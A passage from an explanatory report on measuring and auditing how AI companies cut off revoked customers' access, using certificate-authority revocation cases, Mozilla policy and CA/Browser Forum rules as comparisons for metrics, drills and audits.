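| Share of appeals upheld | Two of 100 revoked users appeal and one wins | The 50% says almost nothing about the 98 who didn't appeal |
| Access still working after cut-off | Three of 20 firms each have one working route out of five | Only 3% of routes still work, but 15% of firms still have access |

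*MALET & Katalina* (2026) examined 857 revoked certificates that malware authors had used to sign Mac programs. The median time from issue to revocation was one day, but the mean was 161 days, and a tenth of the certificates lasted 576 days or more. These times start when the certificate was issued, so they don't show how fast anyone responded to a warning. But one certificate stayed valid for 3,537 days after a malicious program signed with it had appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site.

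The starting time can change the result too. DigiCert filed a public report of its fault at 2:17 a.m. on July 29 but started the 24-hour clock at 10:36 p.m. that day, when it had identified the affected certificates, which gave it more than 20 extra hours. An AI company should start the clock at the first alert and count alerts that nobody has opened. Otherwise, it can improve its average by ignoring the difficult ones.

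A high share of lifted suspensions isn't necessarily bad. In the earlier example of 109 flagged users, the company restored access to about 98, or 90%, after the second check. A company could lower this figure by refusing to clear people. Companies should publish how long innocent users waited as well as how many were cleared.

Cut-off times also need care because a revocation doesn't always take effect when it is recorded. A certificate authority has up to 24 hours to add a revoked certificate to its published list, and a browser may rely on a saved status report valid for up to ten days. Outsiders can check which certificates websites use. *Third Parties and Certificate Revocations* (Calvano, 2024) reports that 1,135 of 13,823 website addresses tested after DigiCert's final deadline, or 8.2%, still presented a revoked certificate. Nobody outside an AI company can scan its customers' access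 in this way, so an auditor would need test accounts.

### Exercises and audits

In July 2025 certificate authorities voted 29 to none, with one abstention, to require every authority to keep a plan for mass revocations and test it each year. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) cites past events that exposed problems with preparation, communication and timely certificate replacement. The plan must define who acts, when it starts and how the authority reaches its customers. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* adds targets for each phase and a review by an independent assessor. Mozilla's sample plan starts when an incident affects at least 100 certificates or 1% of the authority's active ones.

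Mozilla considered testing certificate authorities by requiring them to revoke a random sample of real certificates. In *MRSP 3.0*, a discussion of Mozilla's policy, one authority objected that its contracts let it revoke certificates for security or compliance reasons but not for practice. In January 2025 Wilson changed the proposal to allow discussion exercises, simulations and test systems that don't affect active certificates.

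That protects customers, but a discussion won't reveal that a customer's emergency contact left last year. An AI company can test whether customers are reachable without cutting anyone off, by sending a practice notice and counting how many reply within 24 hours. To test the cut-off itself, it can create a dummy customer with several workspaces, a linked cloud account and an agent already running, revoke that customer's access without warning the staff responsible, and then try every route to the restricted capability.

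Auditors shouldn't rely on the company's account of when it learned of a problem. NETLOCK, a certificate authority, discovered a fault on June 16, 2026 and had 72 hours to file a public report, but it didn't post its own until July 3, after a third party had opened one on June 29. Certificate authorities have a strong reason to take such failures seriously because browser makers can stop trusting them. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* announced that Chrome would end its default trust in NETLOCK and another authority, Chunghwa Telecom, and said that authorities must show real improvement after incidents.

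An auditor could pick 20 alerts at random, including some that staff dismissed, and follow each one through the original logs. The auditor would compare the time of each alert with the time of the user's last successful restricted request, check who made each decision, and ask a few users whether the notice reached them. Laboratories that hold select agents must inspect their own rooms every year and record the faults and repairs. An AI company could likewise record what went wrong in its failed drills and how it fixed the faults, and the next auditor could begin by testing those fixes.
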